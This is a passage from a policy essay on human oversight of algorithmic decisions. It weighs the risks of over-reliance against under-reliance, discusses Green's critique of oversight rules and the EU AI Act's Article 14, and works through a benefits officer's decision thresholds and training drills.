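There is a reasonable case for this imbalance. When an automated system harms someone, investigators can often trace the harm to a particular decision, and officials can write a rule to prevent a recurrence. In the Robodebt scheme, people received debt notices that they could show to a lawyer or a journalist. It is much harder to write a rule for the people whom an unused system would have helped.

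Companies that sell AI have an incentive to advertise its benefits, and hardly anyone makes money by advising against it. Bengio and colleagues warn that organisations and governments have incentives to deploy systems quickly, which leaves less time to evaluate them. Public advice can counterbalance these incentives, and the case for doing so is stronger when the state uses the system, because someone who applies for benefits usually can't apply to a different government instead.

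Trust can also be hard to withdraw. An office that has let its experienced staff go can't easily return to manual decisions. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice that a good system had failed. A public failure may then make people distrust better systems too. Bengio and colleagues argue that such failures can erode trust and slow adoption, so preventing them may protect some of AI's later benefits.

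The main counterargument is that lost benefits are harms too, even when they are hard to trace. That difficulty may even be a reason for officials to give under-reliance *more* attention. Victims, journalists and courts already publicize harms from following a bad system, so public advice may add more by covering harms that nobody else reports.

Commercial pressure is also a better reason for caution when deciding whether to adopt a system than when deciding whether to override it in a particular case. A company may have oversold a system to a hospital, but the doctors who use it can still reject too much of its advice. Employers sometimes press staff to accept a system's output, as in Robodebt, and a warning about over-reliance is then more appropriate. But the Polish advisers mainly needed time and permission to override, which a reminder about automation bias would not have given them.

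Distrust can also last, as it did for the doctor who gave up on a good machine after two unlucky biopsies. Advice that makes people suspicious from the start increases the risk of lasting distrust, because they then give up after fewer bad results.

The case for stressing the risk of over-reliance is strongest for poorly tested systems that make decisions people can't opt out of, especially if the organisation couldn't easily stop using them. It is much weaker for a system that has already outperformed its users in a local trial. Article 14 requires the same warning about automation bias for both.

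### What oversight rules assume

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, criticised oversight rules for assuming that people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes and correct them. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and all of them made this assumption. Twenty restricted decisions made by algorithms alone, 14 stressed that officials must be free to use their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

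The evidence he reviewed mostly contradicts that assumption. He cites experiments like those in earlier sections, as well as cases from policing and the courts. Police in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct at three times the real rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail. In later experiments described by the EDPS, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones.

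Green argues that the rules therefore do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe and shift blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green finds a similar problem in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision about Eric Loomis's sentence. The court accepted the use of a risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence has no purpose. If the score does change some sentences, the court has to decide whether it is good enough to do so, and a judge's freedom to ignore it doesn't show that it is.

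He would instead put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, a government agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that any planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. The choice between person and algorithm would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision needs human discretion.

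| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Green's proposal is more specific than most official advice, and he takes under-reliance seriously. He warns that where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, "too much human involvement could in fact diminish the quality of decisions." But the proposal still favours the status quo, because an agency doesn't have to justify keeping its present method in the way it must justify adopting an algorithm. He does note that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still improve its decisions by other means.

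The proposal could also reject a system that does some good. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, people made 200 errors alone and 150 when they overrode the system in a random half of the disagreements. Random overrides are useless as oversight, so this arrangement would fail Green's requirement that people can oversee the algorithm, even though it would prevent 50 errors. In a real case, hiring managers misused a job test but still made better hires with it than without it.

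Two questions therefore need separate answers: whether human oversight corrects the system's mistakes, and whether people make better decisions with the system than without it. If oversight doesn't correct mistakes, nobody should present it as a safeguard, but the system can still improve decisions overall. Green would probably reply that fewer errors don't justify a system that violates people's rights. He supports banning some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they become.

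His evidence also includes an exception, the child-welfare call workers who could see records that the program had missed. The evidence would better support oversight rules if they required organisations to give overseers that kind of independent information.

### From warnings to instructions

Suppose a benefits officer has to decide whether to stop payments to people a program has flagged as ineligible. Under Article 14, she should remain aware that she might rely on the program too much. NIST would also warn her that she might be unnecessarily averse to it. Both warnings are true, but neither helps her decide whether to stop a particular payment.

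The UN panel warns against both underusing helpful systems and overtrusting unreliable ones. This warning would be useful to the officer's manager, who could test the program and decide whether to keep it. It is less useful to the officer, because even a program that is reliable on average makes mistakes, and she needs to know which flags to doubt.

The EDPS comes closer when it suggests that overseers pay particular attention to false positives or false negatives, whichever do more harm. It contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment with a hospital that misses a breast cancer. The benefits officer could act on this suggestion if given figures for how harmful it is to stop a valid payment compared with continuing an invalid one, and for how often the program's flags are right.

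If stopping a valid payment does four times as much harm as letting an invalid one continue, the officer should stop a payment only when the chance that the person is ineligible is above 80%. The table shows the total harm from 100 flagged payments, counting each invalid payment that continues as one unit.

| Share of flags that are right | Harm if she stops all 100 | Harm if she continues all 100 | Better default |
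|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 70 | Continue the payment |
| 90% | 40 | 90 | Stop the payment |

At 70%, she should continue a flagged payment unless she finds further evidence that the person is ineligible. At 90%, she should stop it unless something specific to the case, such as a document the program hasn't read, raises the chance of eligibility above 20%. An officer who continued most flagged payments would be right in the first office but would rely too little on the program in the second.

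No international body could supply these numbers, because they depend on the program, the claimants and the local view of harm. But public advice could recommend that organisations work them out and give them to staff. Another article of the AI Act already requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy. That isn't quite enough for the officer, because even an accurate system's flags can be mostly false when few claimants are ineligible. She needs the share of correct flags in her own office, updated whenever the program or the benefit rules change.

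The United Nations panel points out that a human reviewer at every step doesn't automatically improve results. It recommends assigning people to tasks that involve great uncertainty, context or ethical judgment, or that machines can't yet verify. The benefits office could apply this advice by letting the program clear simple claims and send those with conflicting records to an officer. It would still need to check a random sample of the simple claims, because a faulty program may report high confidence in wrong decisions.

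Drills could test whether staff follow such instructions. The EDPS recommends a method from airport security, in which software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefits office could plant incorrect flags among the real ones. But if it planted only incorrect flags, an officer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. The drill should also include correct flags that look doubtful at first, and count how many of those the officer rejects.
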